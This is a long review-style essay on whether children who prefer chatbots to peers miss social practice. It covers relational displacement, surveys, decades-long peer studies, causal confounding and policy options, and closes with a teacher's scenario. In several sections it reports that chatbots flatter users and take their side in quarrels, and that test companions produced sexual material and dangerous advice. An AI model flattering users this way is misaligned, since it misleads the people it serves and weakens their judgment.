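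The experiment weakens the idea that any chatbot that behaves like a friend must keep a child from learning. The chatbot most children preferred sent the student back to the group. But it also promised to be there at any time, which a 12-year-old friend with homework and a bedtime can't do. A child who gets used to that may be disappointed when a friend takes a day to reply.

### The argument about relational displacement

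Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, has spent 20 years studying how teenagers handle romance. She films couples as they discuss jealousy. Some deny being jealous, while others accuse each other or talk it over calmly. As she told the Center for the Developing Adolescent, a boy may tell his girlfriend to stop talking to someone, and she may agree or ask what he means. Ha thinks teenagers learn a range of responses from many small exchanges like these, and lose some of this practice if they take the conflict to a chatbot.

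Ha and her colleagues develop this argument in a paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, which ASU News describes in *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. Two of her co-authors, Jessica Ramirez and Susana Ortega, are high school students aged 16 and 17 on a youth advisory board.

The authors call it "relational displacement" when adolescents talk to AI instead of people. They are most concerned about difficult conversations, such as those with a friend after a falling-out, because a teenager who avoids them may not learn how to have them. They also warn of "maladaptive relational learning", in which a teenager who is used to instant replies and constant approval comes to expect the same from friends and partners. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* adds that when friends fall short of that standard, the teenager may withdraw from them and rely even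 more on AI.

Students who met with the researchers described some teenagers who asked chatbots to take their side after arguments with a partner, and others who asked AI for homework help when they might have asked a classmate. One student said it had become almost impossible to avoid using AI. Ortega said that most of the teenagers worried that AI was replacing human connection, and that someone who is always satisfied gets no experience with obstacles.

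The argument also covers chatbots used for homework rather than companionship. A shy sixth grader who is stuck on fractions has an excuse to text a classmate and start a conversation, and a chatbot that explains fractions removes that excuse. Surveys limited to loneliness or emotional support would miss this effect. It is unknown how often such texts lead to friendships, and many probably end once the homework question is answered.

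The testimony makes the mechanism easier to picture, but it isn't evidence of how common the mechanism is. Students who advise researchers or meet with them about AI may think about it more than their classmates do, and the advisers whose ages are known are older than middle schoolers. Ha's examples of jealous couples also fit a 16-year-old better than an 11-year-old.

Ha and her co-authors don't want to keep teenagers away from AI altogether. They see benefits for those with little access to other support, such as rural, disabled or LGBTQ teenagers, and they think a well-designed chatbot could help users reflect and direct them back to people. Ha is now recruiting 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for an 18-month study. The participants will share data from their phones, which should show what they do when a conflict starts, not only what they remember about it.

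### Skills that teenagers say they carried over

The main evidence against premise 4 comes from teenagers who say that practice with chatbots helped them with people. In the 2025 survey by Robb and Mann, 39 percent of the 758 teenagers who had used AI companions said they had practiced social skills with the companions and then used those skills in real life. That is about 28 percent of the whole sample. Among companion users, girls were more likely to say so than boys, by 45 to 34 percent.

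The skill users most often carried over was starting a conversation (18 percent), followed by giving advice (14 percent) and expressing emotions (13 percent). Only 11 percent mentioned apologizing or resolving conflicts, the skills closest to what Prinstein thinks children miss.

The way the researchers asked the question probably inflated these numbers. They listed skills and asked which ones teenagers had practiced with AI companions and then used in real life. Teenagers could also pick "other" or, as 60 percent did, say they didn't practice social skills with AI. But they had no way to say that practicing hadn't helped, so nearly everyone who practiced counts as a success.

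Other answers in the survey suggest that few teenagers set out to practice. Users could give up to three reasons for using companions, and only 7 percent said that it helped them practice social skills. Some of the 39 percent may have concluded afterward that ordinary chats had taught them something. Education Week (2025) reported that Michael Robb suspected some teenagers had confused companions with general chatbots.

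Younger children practice too. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of children aged 9 to 17, 40 percent of those who used AI had practiced conversations or social skills with it (Lamplighter, 2026). The San Mateo Daily Journal reports that children who found it harder to make friends were more likely to do this, so those who most need practice are seeking it out. The survey didn't establish whether their friendships improved.

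The Rithm Project's survey gives a better idea of how practice and avoidance differ. According to The 74, 53 percent of the 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 who were surveyed set clear boundaries with AI and used it alongside human support. Lee and her colleagues also examined about 1,500 answers from people who had asked AI for relationship advice or help with their emotions. Many wanted to vent or sort out their feelings, some wanted advice about a conflict, and others wanted to know what someone's behavior meant, such as whether a girl who made eye contact liked them.

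Some said they now understood their emotions better or felt more prepared to discuss them with the people in their lives. Lee finds this promising. She is less sure about young people who ask AI to interpret a glance or a text message, since they might get better at reading such signals or might stop learning to do it themselves. She told the panel this question still needs research.

Trials are a more direct test than surveys of whether chatbots can teach social skills, but the few available have involved narrow skills or particular groups. Researchers at Stanford built a chatbot called Noora to coach autistic adolescents and adults. It gives them statements to respond to, then comments on how empathetic their replies are. In a randomized trial, people who practiced with Noora for four weeks became better at empathetic replies than people on a waiting list, and the improvement carried over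 to conversations with people.

Noora is the clearest case of a chatbot teaching a social skill that people then used away from the screen. But a conversation set up by researchers is easier than one at a lunch table, and replying kindly to someone's bad news is only one part of friendship. Noora also corrected its users, unlike a companion chatbot that praises whatever a child types.

The experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn supports the same conclusion. People who used a chatbot to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it. The experiment measured whether they had the conversation, which is closer to real life than a rating of confidence. Neither trial shows that a middle schooler who practices with a chatbot gets along better with classmates months later.

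### Rehearsing for people, avoiding them, and letting the chatbot write

A child who asks a chatbot "my friend is mad at me, what do I do?" may be about to call the friend or may be looking for a reason not to. Her question is the same either way, so researchers need to know what she does next. If she talks to her friend at the bus stop the next day, she has used the chatbot to practice. If she feels better after the chat and avoids her friend, she has used it to escape the quarrel, even if its advice was excellent.

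The Rithm Project distinguishes Social Processors, who used AI as one tool among many, from Private Processors, who used it in place of people because they felt they couldn't bring their problems to anyone around them. According to Kashyap Rajesh, a student who consulted on the project's report, the number of friends people had barely predicted whether they became dependent on AI, and feeling like a burden to others predicted it better.

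If that holds for younger children, a teacher who looks for chatbot users among the children sitting alone at lunch will miss some who are avoiding people. A popular 12-year-old may tell her friends everything except what worries her. Julia Freeland Fisher, who advised on the study, argues that people build trust by burdening one another. When Jess admits that she was nervous about the audition, she gives Nora a chance to be kind and makes it easier for Nora to admit something in return. A girl who takes her worries to a chatbot to spare her friends doesn't find out that they would have wanted to help.

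A child can also go back to her friend and still learn little if the chatbot has done the thinking for her. Nora could ask the chatbot to write an apology and send it to Jess. Jess might forgive her, and a study that counted repaired friendships would count this as a success, but Nora would not have worked out for herself why the joke hurt. Pranav Khadpe, another of the *Science* researchers, compares a flattering chatbot to an instructor who gives students the answer whenever they are stuck. The comparison fits even better when the chatbot writes the apology. One of the young people Lee works with calls AI a "mask machine" because his generation passes its texts, direct messages and emails through it.

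Liemandt says she designed her own app to prevent this. It coaches teenagers without telling them what to say. If a boy wants to ask a girl out, it suggests practicing for rejection so that he can ask her in person. She says teenagers downloaded it almost 100,000 times, which shows demand for advice but not whether anyone learned from it.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A chatbot that disagrees, asks about the other person and lets the child find her own words can probably teach parts of a social skill, such as how to begin an apology. It can't give her the experience of being forgiven by someone who might have refused. Flattering chatbots fit Prinstein's description much better, and the *Science* experiments suggest users will tend to prefer them.

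Even good practice does little for a child who has no peers to talk to. A boy whose classmates ignore him can practice opening lines with a chatbot every evening, but he can't learn whether they work unless a classmate answers.

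## Whether missed peer experience has lifelong costs

Suppose the boy whose classmates ignore him spends all of sixth grade practicing opening lines with a chatbot. By summer he is probably worse than other children at joining a group. According to premise 5, he stays worse at it, and this still harms his friendships, marriage or job when he is 35.

A boy who preferred chatbots to peers in middle school might catch up later. If he joins a theater club at 15, a year of rehearsals may teach him the social skills his classmates learned in middle school. But he could suffer lasting harm even if he catches up. If he hated school so much that he dropped out at 16, he could be good with people by 20 and still have no diploma. Most long-term studies have measured outcomes such as illness, crime and depression, not adult social skills.

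### Long-term studies of friendship and acceptance

Psychologists have long claimed that children who get along badly with their peers grow into troubled adults. *Peer Relations and Later Personal Adjustment* (Parker and Asher, 1987) reviewed the evidence on whether children who were disliked, aggressive, or shy and withdrawn were more likely to drop out of school, commit crimes or become mentally ill. In general, children with poor peer relations were at greater risk. The evidence was clearest for dropping out and crime, and for children who were disliked or aggressive. Researchers had not yet adequately tested whether shy and withdrawn children did worse.

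This gap is a problem for Prinstein's argument, because a child who retreats to an agreeable chatbot seems more withdrawn than aggressive. Children who hit their classmates may well end up in court, but their outcomes are a poor basis for predicting what happens to children who avoid their peers.

In a 1998 study, Catherine Bagwell, Andrew Newcomb and William Bukowski compared 60 young adults twelve years after fifth grade, when 30 of them had a stable, mutual best friend and 30 did not. Those who had such a friend thought better of themselves as adults, even after the researchers accounted for how competent they had felt as children. How well their lives were going overall was linked to peer rejection instead, and those whom classmates had rejected less were doing better. Friendlessness and rejection both went with more psychological symptoms in adulthood, but neither predicted them independently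 of the other. With groups this small, a difference has to reach about half a standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Joseph Allen's group at the University of Virginia has followed more people for longer. The researchers recruited 184 seventh and eighth graders from a public middle school and stayed in touch with most of them into their thirties. At 15 and 16 the participants brought in their closest friends, and the researchers asked about trust, communication and alienation in the friendship, Connecticut Public (2017) reported. *Close Friendship Strength and Broader Peer Group Desirability* (Narr, Allen and colleagues, 2017) reports how 169 participants had changed by age 25. Those with stronger close friendships in mid-adolescence had gained self-worth relative to the others, and had become less anxious and depressed.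 Being sought after by the wider peer group did not predict these benefits, and it predicted more social anxiety. Bagwell, who took no part in this research, told Connecticut Public that few findings in the field were as rigorous.

Allen's group later found that participants were more prone to worry and unhappiness between the ages of 27 and 32 if their closest friends had rated the friendship as less close when the participants were 15 to 17. The same was true of participants who had named a different closest friend at 17 than at 16. Together, the friendship measures explained 12 percent of the differences in worry and unhappiness, over and above gender, family income and the participants' anxiety, depression and behavior problems as teenagers. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, which is large for a prediction over more than ten years.

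However, these were mostly high school friendships. If the benefit comes from having a close, steady friend at 16, a 12-year-old who has fallen behind still has several years to find one. Peers also seemed to matter after adolescence. Participants who, according to their mothers, got along poorly with friends at 23 became more prone to worry and unhappiness over the following years.

### The Stockholm schoolchildren of 1966

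Much larger studies rely on one question that sixth graders across the Stockholm area answered in 1966. Each child named the three classmates they most liked to work with. *Is there a peer status gradient in mortality?* (Almquist, Östberg and Modin, 2023) links the answers to death records for 12,109 people born in 1953 and follows them from age 14 to 67.

| Classmates who named the child at 13 | Share of children | Died by 67 | Death rate, compared with the top group | Estimated years of life lost |
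|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 31% | 9.0% | – | – |
| 2 or 3 | 37% | 11.2% | 23% higher | 2.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 13.6% | 52% higher | 5.1 |
| None | 11% | 15.5% | 63% higher | 5.9 |

The last two columns adjust for gender, class size and family circumstances, including parents' education and occupation. The years lost are differences in the age by which half of each group will have died. That age is a projection, because nearly nine in ten people were still alive when the study ended. Estimates based on earlier deaths gave similar results.

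Until about age 40 the groups had similar chances of dying, so a study that stopped at 35 would have missed the difference. If poor peer relations do cause harm, some of it may take decades to appear.

The children Almquist and colleagues counted, whom no classmate chose, are a different group from Prinstein's, who prefer chatbots to classmates. The groups are close in size, since nearly three children in a class of 25 would have gone unchosen. But a well-liked girl who confides only in a chatbot could have been near the top of the Swedish ranking. The question also partly measured how clever a child seemed, since children like to work with someone who knows the answers.

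Prinstein draws on research of this kind in his 2017 book *Popular*, which separates being liked from having status. He argues that likable children tend to become happier, healthier and more successful adults, while high status often goes with later problems. The Stockholm results fit this view fairly well, because children mostly choose work partners they like. The Virginia results fit it less well, because a close friendship predicted better mental health but being sought after by the wider group did not.

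Neither set of results measures how much time children spent with peers, which is what a chatbot would take away. A boy can be well liked and still spend every afternoon alone, or spend all his time with classmates who dislike him.

### Whether an earlier trait explains both

The main objection to using long-term studies that link poor peer relations in childhood to troubles in adulthood as evidence for premise 5 is that an earlier problem could have caused both. For example, a girl who is anxious at 8 may avoid other children at 12 and still be anxious, with few friends, at 30. Her anxiety could explain both outcomes, and more time with classmates might have changed nothing. Shyness, early depression, a bad temper or trouble at home could produce the same pattern.

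A trait that affects both peer relations and adult outcomes can make the two correlate even if its effects are not very large. In an invented example, children who are one standard deviation more anxious have peer relations and adult outcomes that are each 0.4 standard deviations worse, and peer relations have no effect on adult outcomes. The two would still have a correlation of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

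Researchers deal with this by measuring the trait early and comparing children who had the same score. But questionnaires measure traits imperfectly. If only 60 percent of the variation in anxiety scores reflects real differences in anxiety, adjusting for the scores lowers the false correlation from 0.16 to about 0.07 instead of to zero, and the remainder can be mistaken for an effect of peers.

*Childhood peer relationship problems and psychosocial adjustment in late adolescence* (Woodward and Fergusson, 1999) used data from a study that followed children in Christchurch, New Zealand. Children whose teachers reported many problems with peers at 9 were more likely at 18 to have broken the law or misused drugs or alcohol. Adjusting for characteristics of the children and their families, above all the children's existing behavior problems, removed most of these differences. Woodward and Fergusson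 concluded that the peer problems were probably not a cause.

That conclusion weakens the link between peer relations and crime, one of the clearest in the 1987 review. The children with peer problems also had no higher risk of anxiety disorders or major depression at 18, which is evidence against Prinstein's prediction of lifelong anxiety and depression. Still, teachers may overlook a quiet child who has no friends, and some people first become depressed long after 18.

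Allen's group dealt with the objection better than most researchers have. They adjusted for the teenagers' earlier symptoms and asked friends to describe the friendship, so a participant's low mood could not bias both the friendship rating and the later measure of unhappiness. But they had not measured proneness to worry in adolescence with the questionnaire they used later, and they accept that something unmeasured could have caused both the weak friendships and the later unhappiness. Klima and Repetti's finding that depressive symptoms predicted weaker friendships, and not the other way around, is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

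The Swedish mortality study adjusted for family background but not for the child's own traits. *Childhood peer status and circulatory disease in adulthood* (Miething and Almquist, 2020) adjusted for both in the same cohort. It followed 11,400 people to age 63, by which time 1,668 had been in the hospital with a circulatory disease (one affecting the heart or blood vessels). Before adjustment, men whom no classmate had named at 13 had a 54 percent higher rate of such disease than men in the top group. Adjusting for family circumstances, cognitive ability, school marks, conduct, violent crime, and mental illness and alcohol problems in adulthood reduced the gap to 34 percent among men, and from 61 to 33 percent among women.

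Other differences between the children therefore explain much, but not all, of the link. Some of the adjustments were crude. For example, teachers rated the conduct of more than 98 percent of the children "very good", so the ratings were little help in distinguishing calm children from difficult ones. Miething and Almquist also had no data on childhood shyness, depression, bullying or abuse.

Random assignment would solve the problem. Researchers can't assign children to spend sixth grade without friends, but they can assign some to extra help, as they did in Montreal in the 1980s. That program taught self-control and social skills to disruptive boys from poor backgrounds for two years, starting at age 7 (Algan, 2014). *The Impact of Childhood Social Skills and Self-Control Training* (Algan, Beasley and colleagues, 2022) reports how the boys fared as adults, based on government records.

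As teenagers, the boys in the program were more trusting and had more self-control than the boys who had not received the training. As young adults they belonged to more social groups, had more education and committed fewer crimes, and later they were more likely to be married and employed. They earned about 20 percent more a year from work and received almost 40 percent less in state benefits. Algan and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on the program had returned about 11 dollars by the time the men were 39.

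This experiment is better evidence than any of the surveys that learning to get along with others in childhood can matter decades later. It only partly supports Prinstein's claim that social skills affect adult life, because the program also taught self-control, and a boy who loses his temper less may stay in school for that reason alone. The boys also differed from the children Prinstein worries about, since they were younger and had been disruptive in kindergarten. The experiment does show that children can recover from a bad start, at least if they get help early.

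### Whether teenagers can learn social skills late

We can still only guess whether the boy in the theater club would catch up. Trials of social skills training for teenagers offer some evidence that he could, but most of them involve autistic teenagers, whose difficulties have causes other than lost practice.

One widely tested program is the Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills (PEERS), for autistic teenagers aged 13 to 18. *Variables Associated With Successful Treatment Outcomes of Autistic Youth Enrolled in PEERS* describes 14 sessions of 90 minutes in which the teenagers learn to make and keep friends, manage conflicts and cope with teasing and rejection. They act out situations in the sessions, and their homework includes getting together with peers. Parents learn the same skills so they can coach their children at home.

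*Program for the Education and Enrichment of Relational Skills (PEERS®) for Italy* reports on a randomized trial in which teenagers' gains lasted at least three months after the program. They knew more about how to behave socially than before it, and their parents said the teenagers arranged more get-togethers. The teenagers also reported more invitations from peers, which are a demanding test because someone else has to decide to send them. But the three-month comparison was with the same teenagers before the program, so some of the improvement could have come from growing older.

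Families who have worked hard at a program can also overstate its benefits when they report on it. In *Perceived and Observed Treatment Gains Following PEERS*, Veytsman, Baker and colleagues (2022) therefore observed 13 autistic teenagers in conversation, as well as asking them and their parents about progress. The teenagers' conversation skills improved, and the progress that families reported was still there four months later. But the sample was tiny, and because the comparison group was teenagers without autism, the study can't show how the 13 would have done without the program.

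Other training has done less well. Kjøbli and Ogden (2014), in *A randomized effectiveness trial of individual child social skills training*, randomly assigned 198 children aged 3 to 12 with behavior problems to either 8 to 10 individual sessions or the usual help. Most measures improved in both groups. The training's only advantage was that parents reported fewer behavior problems immediately afterward, and this had disappeared by six months. The children were younger than those in PEERS and had different problems. Still, the contrast fits the idea that much of the learning comes from practice with peers, since PEERS has teenagers go out and meet them.

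If teenagers who have always found other people hard to read can improve after 13, a child who has only lost a year of practice probably can too. In the trial of the chatbot Noora, adults were among those who learned to give more empathetic replies. This evidence doesn't rule out a sensitive period in which such learning comes more easily, but premise 5 is true only if the learning later becomes so hard, or so rare, that people never catch up.

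Learning social skills late could become rare even if it stays easy. By 16, most friendship groups have formed, and classmates expect a boy to know how to apologize. They forgive a clumsy joke less readily than they would at 11. If he gets fewer invitations as a result, he gets less practice and may fall further behind. Miething and Almquist cite a theory of cumulative disadvantage, in which early setbacks add up like this over a lifetime. On this account, a lasting loss comes from missed chances to practice, not from a brain that can no longer learn, so one patient friend or a good program might end it at any age.

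### The COVID-19 school closures

School closures during the COVID-19 pandemic kept a large part of a generation away from their peers. Following these children could eventually show whether early adolescents make up for what they miss. It is too early to know how their adult lives as a whole will turn out, because those who were 10 to 14 in spring 2020 were only about 16 to 21 at the end of 2026.

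A search found no follow-up study that tested whether early adolescents who spent longer out of school had weaker social skills years later. The Dutch study of adolescents in the first lockdown did not follow them into adulthood.

A follow-up of children who lived through the pandemic school closures would be hard to interpret. Nearly every child lost time with peers, so researchers would have to compare places where schools reopened early with places where they stayed closed, and those places also differed in income and infection rates. If the children had caught up by 18, that would be evidence against a permanent loss from a year or so of reduced contact.

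Evidence from the school closures would be weaker when applied to chatbots. After the closures, children returned to classmates who were as out of practice as they were, so they could all relearn social skills together. A girl who spends seventh grade with a chatbot falls behind classmates who kept practicing.

### How a small average can hide a large loss

Even if every step in Prinstein's argument were true, the average effect could be tiny. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that children whose preference for chatbots is one standard deviation stronger spend 0.2 standard deviations less time with peers. Each standard deviation of lost time lowers social skills by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost skill makes some adult outcome, such as satisfaction with friendships, 0.2 standard deviations worse. If the preference affects adult life in no other way,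 the whole effect is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 standard deviations.

On a scale like an IQ test's, where a standard deviation is 15 points, this comes to 0.12 points. Researchers would need to follow about 120,000 children, ten times as many as in the Stockholm mortality study, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Multiplied together, these links produce an effect close to zero. Each would still seem worth publishing to a psychologist who found it, and a parent who read about them one after another could easily conclude that chatbots ruin lives. The result depends heavily on the size of the links. If each were 0.5, the effect would be 0.125, nearly 16 times as large. Preferring chatbots may also affect adult life in other ways. A child who talks to a chatbot until 2 a.m. loses sleep as well as social practice, while another may get advice that saves a friendship.

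The calculation also counts every lost hour as equally harmful, which is probably wrong. A boy who stops seeing his only friend gets almost no practice, while a girl with four friends still gets plenty if she sees them slightly less.

In another invented example, 120 of 1,000 middle schoolers prefer chatbots. Of these, 110 see their friends as much as ever and lose nothing. The other ten give up peers almost entirely, and as adults they are one standard deviation worse off than they would have been. A loss that size would move someone from the middle of the population to below about 84 percent of it. The average loss is about 0.08 standard deviations among the 120 and 0.01 among all 1,000. A study that reported only the average for all 1,000 would make the severe effect on ten children look negligible.

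Some real data have this shape. Among the Swedish men, those named by one classmate at 13 had almost the same risk of circulatory disease as the top group after adjustment. Only those named by nobody had a clearly higher risk. This fits Cynthia Erdley's remark that there is a huge difference between having no friends and having one. Among women, though, the risk rose more gradually, and in the mortality study, children with one nomination did almost as badly as those with none.

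*Brain and molecular mechanisms underlying the nonlinear association between close friendships* describes a curved relationship between American children's number of close friends and their mental health. For social problems, the curve explained only 0.43 percent more of the variation among children than a straight line did. But most children have some friends, so a sharp difference among those with few or none would barely affect a figure for the whole sample. The researchers measured friendships and problems at the same time, so the result can't show which came first.

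Premise 5 is most likely to be true, if it is true of anyone, of the few children who give up peers for years. Device records already show a few very heavy users, but how much of any later loss to blame on the chatbot depends heavily on whether such a child gave up friends or never had any.

No study has followed children who prefer chatbots into adulthood. ChatGPT has existed for only four years, and research on chatbots and social life covers much shorter periods than the studies of friendship. For example, in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 ChatGPT users, some of whom gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Allen's group has followed its participants to age 32, which a child who is 12 in 2026 will not reach until 2046. For now, the case for a lifelong loss depends on studies of people who had few friends or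 low standing for other reasons, some of which may have existed before middle school.

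## What the argument would justify doing

Adults who worry about middle schoolers and chatbots can restrict the chatbots, have companies redesign them, or help the children find other people to spend time with. Prinstein's argument supports some of these remedies more than others, because each depends on a different premise.

### Which premise supports which remedy

In the hypothetical school described earlier, 20 pupils started talking to a chatbot in September and 10 of them were lonely in May. Suppose the principal had kept chatbots away from all 20. If chatbots were displacing friends, only 4 would have been lonely in May, so the ban would have kept 6 pupils from being lonely. If the pupils were using chatbots to compensate for a lack of company, 10 would have been lonely with or without the ban. If chatbots were helping some of them approach classmates, 14 would have been lonely under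 the ban.

| If the problem is that | What would help | Whom it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots take time from friends | Limits on use | A child with no friends to go back to |
| Lonely children have nobody else | Help in finding a friend | A child who has friends but hides his worries from them |
| Flattery makes children stubborn in a quarrel | Chatbots that disagree and ask about the other person | A child whom classmates ignore |
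| Children get too little practice with one another | More shared work and play at school | A bullied child, unless adults stop the bullying |

Time limits are an imprecise remedy even for displacement. Judging by Aura's device records, a one-hour daily limit would affect very few children, though it might help those few a good deal. It would do nothing for a girl who spends five minutes complaining to a chatbot about a friend and then never calls the friend.

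For children who are compensating, taking the chatbot away may remove the only company they have. One in eight British children who use chatbots do so because they have no one else to talk to, and among vulnerable children it is nearly one in four (Etzioni, 2026, *Etzioni on AI*). In a survey of more than 24,000 students in England, 2.7 percent used chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). Nearly all of them were also getting help from friends, family or professionals, but about two-thirds still wanted more.

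Helping a lonely child may not require finding them a close friend straight away. In Dunn's experiment, another student eased loneliness more than a chatbot did, even though the two students had never met and communicated only by text for about two weeks, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The chatbot improved students' mood, but Ruo-Ning Li, one of the researchers, thinks it may have done less for loneliness because students had no chance to give it anything back. The participants were university students, and a 12-year-old might find a stranger harder to talk to.

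Premise 5 affects how long adults can reasonably wait for better evidence. If missed practice does permanent harm, it makes sense to act early, because later research can't help the children already harmed. If children can catch up at 15, waiting does less harm, and a restriction that might leave lonely children worse off is harder to justify. Prinstein leans toward acting early. He told Coons that without independent research, young people are "unwitting subjects in a vast, unregulated experiment".

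### What Prinstein asked for

Prinstein answered the senators in 2025 as an officer of the American Psychological Association (APA). He wanted Congress to make companies responsible for safety, and he did not ask for a ban. Before releasing any chatbot that children can use, a company would have to have it independently tested for possible harm to their psychological and social development. The chatbot's default settings for young users would limit constant agreement and other features that keep them talking. The chatbot would also make clear throughout that it isn't human, and a qualified person would review conversations that reveal a serious danger, such as abuse.

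Prinstein considers parental controls useful but far from sufficient. He told Booker that most parents have never used the products their children use. When Schiff asked how companies could build in warning signs, Prinstein suggested looking for sessions lasting hours, late-night use and children who retreat to the chatbot after a rejection. A parent might get a notice that use was much higher than usual that week, without seeing the conversations. The child might get a suggestion to take a break and "connect with someone offline".

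These suggestions are hard to reconcile with Prinstein's concern for privacy. He objects that companies record and analyze children's "every fear and intimate disclosure". But a company can't tell that a boy has come to its chatbot because of a quarrel unless it analyzes what he types. Counting hours of use would be less intrusive, but it would miss him if he typed for only five minutes.

Most of what Prinstein asked for addresses flattery (premise 4), and the monitoring also addresses displacement (premise 2). Much less of it would help a lonely child find a friend. A boy with nobody to connect with offline can't do much with a suggestion to connect offline. Prinstein's closest request is for federal money for AI literacy programs in schools, which would teach children to evaluate what chatbots produce and to build healthy relationships. It is unconfirmed whether he proposed anything further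 in September 2026.

The APA's June 2025 health advisory on AI and adolescents similarly recommends safeguards around simulated relationships, different designs for adolescents and adults, and teaching AI literacy, but not a general ban.

### Bans, safer design and education

Common Sense Media is stricter. Its 2026 report, *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI*, describes AI companionship as unsafe for anyone under 18, and KION quotes its warning to parents of "unacceptable risks". Its reasons are largely about safety. Robb and Mann cite tests in which AI companions readily produced sexual material and dangerous advice. Such risks would be reasons to keep children away from companions even if every child who used one had plenty of friends, so a parent can agree with Common Sense Media and still doubt Prinstein's argument about social skills.

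A ban would be hard to enforce. Most popular chatbots already have a minimum age of 13, NPR notes, yet many younger children use them. So many of the middle schoolers in Prinstein's count are probably under the minimum age for the chatbots they prefer. Companies can restrict particular features. Character.AI closed off open-ended chat, and Meta planned to let parents block its AI characters on Instagram, according to Egypt Independent. But a child who loses access to a companion chatbot can still confide in a general assistant.

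Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against banning chatbots for minors, setting time limits by law or making a scapegoat of sycophancy. The report, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepts that recent child suicides show a need for regulation. But Ambrose objects that bans cut children off from useful tools and that age checks make companies collect more personal data. Ambrose instead proposes letting parents mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and requiring services with age-restricted content to check for that mark. Ambrose also favors digital literacy and better parental controls, including time limits that families choose.

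This relies heavily on parents, but in a Common Sense Media survey published in June 2026, more than 4 in 10 children said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety. Ambrose is also too quick to set sycophancy aside. People tend to go back to a chatbot that flatters them, so a company that makes its own less agreeable risks losing users to a competitor. That is a good reason to put the requirement in law, as Prinstein wants, rather than leave it to the industry.

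Thao Ha and her co-authors also prefer better design to a ban. They want a chatbot that directs users back to people, but it would mainly help a child who has somebody to go back to.

Others emphasize education more. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week that teenagers are very capable of understanding how chatbots work, and that teachers can help them see how a chatbot's response differs from a person's. Children and Screens' *Chatbots, AI Companions, and Youth* advises adults to notice when a child attributes human qualities to a chatbot and to talk about the chatbot's limits.

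Such lessons might keep a child from mistaking a chatbot for a friend, but they are a weak defense against flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery swayed people even when they thought it came from AI, so reminders that a chatbot isn't human may also do little against it. A lesson on flattery might work better if pupils described a quarrel to a chatbot from each side in turn and saw whether it agreed with both.

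### US law on minors and companion chatbots

As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a law on children's use of chatbots for companionship, and whether it did so later that fall is unconfirmed. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Several bills from 2026 rely more on safeguards and parents. The SAFE KIDS Act, which John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support and companionship, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A July bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion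 chatbots* (2026). In August, a Senate committee advanced four online safety proposals covering chatbots and addictive design. They were likely to clash with a package that the House had already passed and that several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Some states have acted sooner. California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products, according to McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026). If those rules exempt general assistants, much of children's use of chatbots for companionship could fall outside the law.

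### A 12-year-old who spends every break with a chatbot

Suppose a teacher notices that Leo, who is 12, spends every break on a bench typing to a chatbot. The breaks are too short for California's three-hour reminder to appear, and she can't tell from across the playground what he is using the chatbot for. In the Rithm Project study that KEYT covered, 39 percent of young people used AI mainly as a practical tool, and 15 percent talked to AI characters in a more intimate, companion-like way.

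The teacher should first make sure Leo is safe. NPR reported that in the Jed Foundation's survey, students who used AI when in distress were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. The foundation's Kayla Anderson cautioned that this doesn't show AI use was the cause. If Leo talks about hurting himself, or about someone hurting him, the teacher should tell the school counselor that day and discuss the chatbot later.

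Otherwise she needs to know what Leo did at break before he had the chatbot, which his teacher from last year may remember. She also needs to know whom he could sit with now, and she can watch whether anyone greets him. To learn what he talks to the chatbot about, she has to ask Leo, who may not bring it up himself. The Washington Times (2026) reported that most people aged 12 to 21 who seek emotional support from chatbots don't tell anyone they do.

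She will probably learn more by asking him what the chatbot is good at than by asking why he isn't playing. PBS News' *Why the tween years are a good time to talk* (2026) suggests asking children how these products make them feel and why companies built the products that way. She should also think before telling his parents what he says, because he may be asking the chatbot about something he isn't ready to tell them.

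Perhaps Leo played soccer with two friends until November, and they still wave him over. That looks like displacement, so a rule that phones stay in bags at break is worth trying. The teacher can then watch Leo for two weeks. If he goes back to the game, the rule was probably enough. If he sits on the same bench with nothing to do, she has misjudged the problem and should find out whether he fell out with the other two.

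Or Leo may have changed schools in September and have nobody to sit with. Taking his phone would then leave him just as alone, and more visibly so. He needs at least one classmate to spend time with, and the teacher can make that more likely by pairing him for a project with a patient boy who likes the same games. ASCD's *Bots for Belonging*, written for educators, recommends more collaborative work in class and set times for pupils to get to know one another. Either would spare him from having to walk up to a group and ask to join. If classmates are bullying him, the school has to stop that first. Limits on the phone can wait until he has someone to spend break with.

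If Leo quarreled with his best friend last week and the chatbot keeps telling him he was right, he still has a friendship he could lose. The teacher can ask him how his friend would describe the quarrel. She might suggest that he ask the chatbot the same question, then help him find a quiet moment to talk to his friend. Neither she nor the chatbot should write the apology for him.

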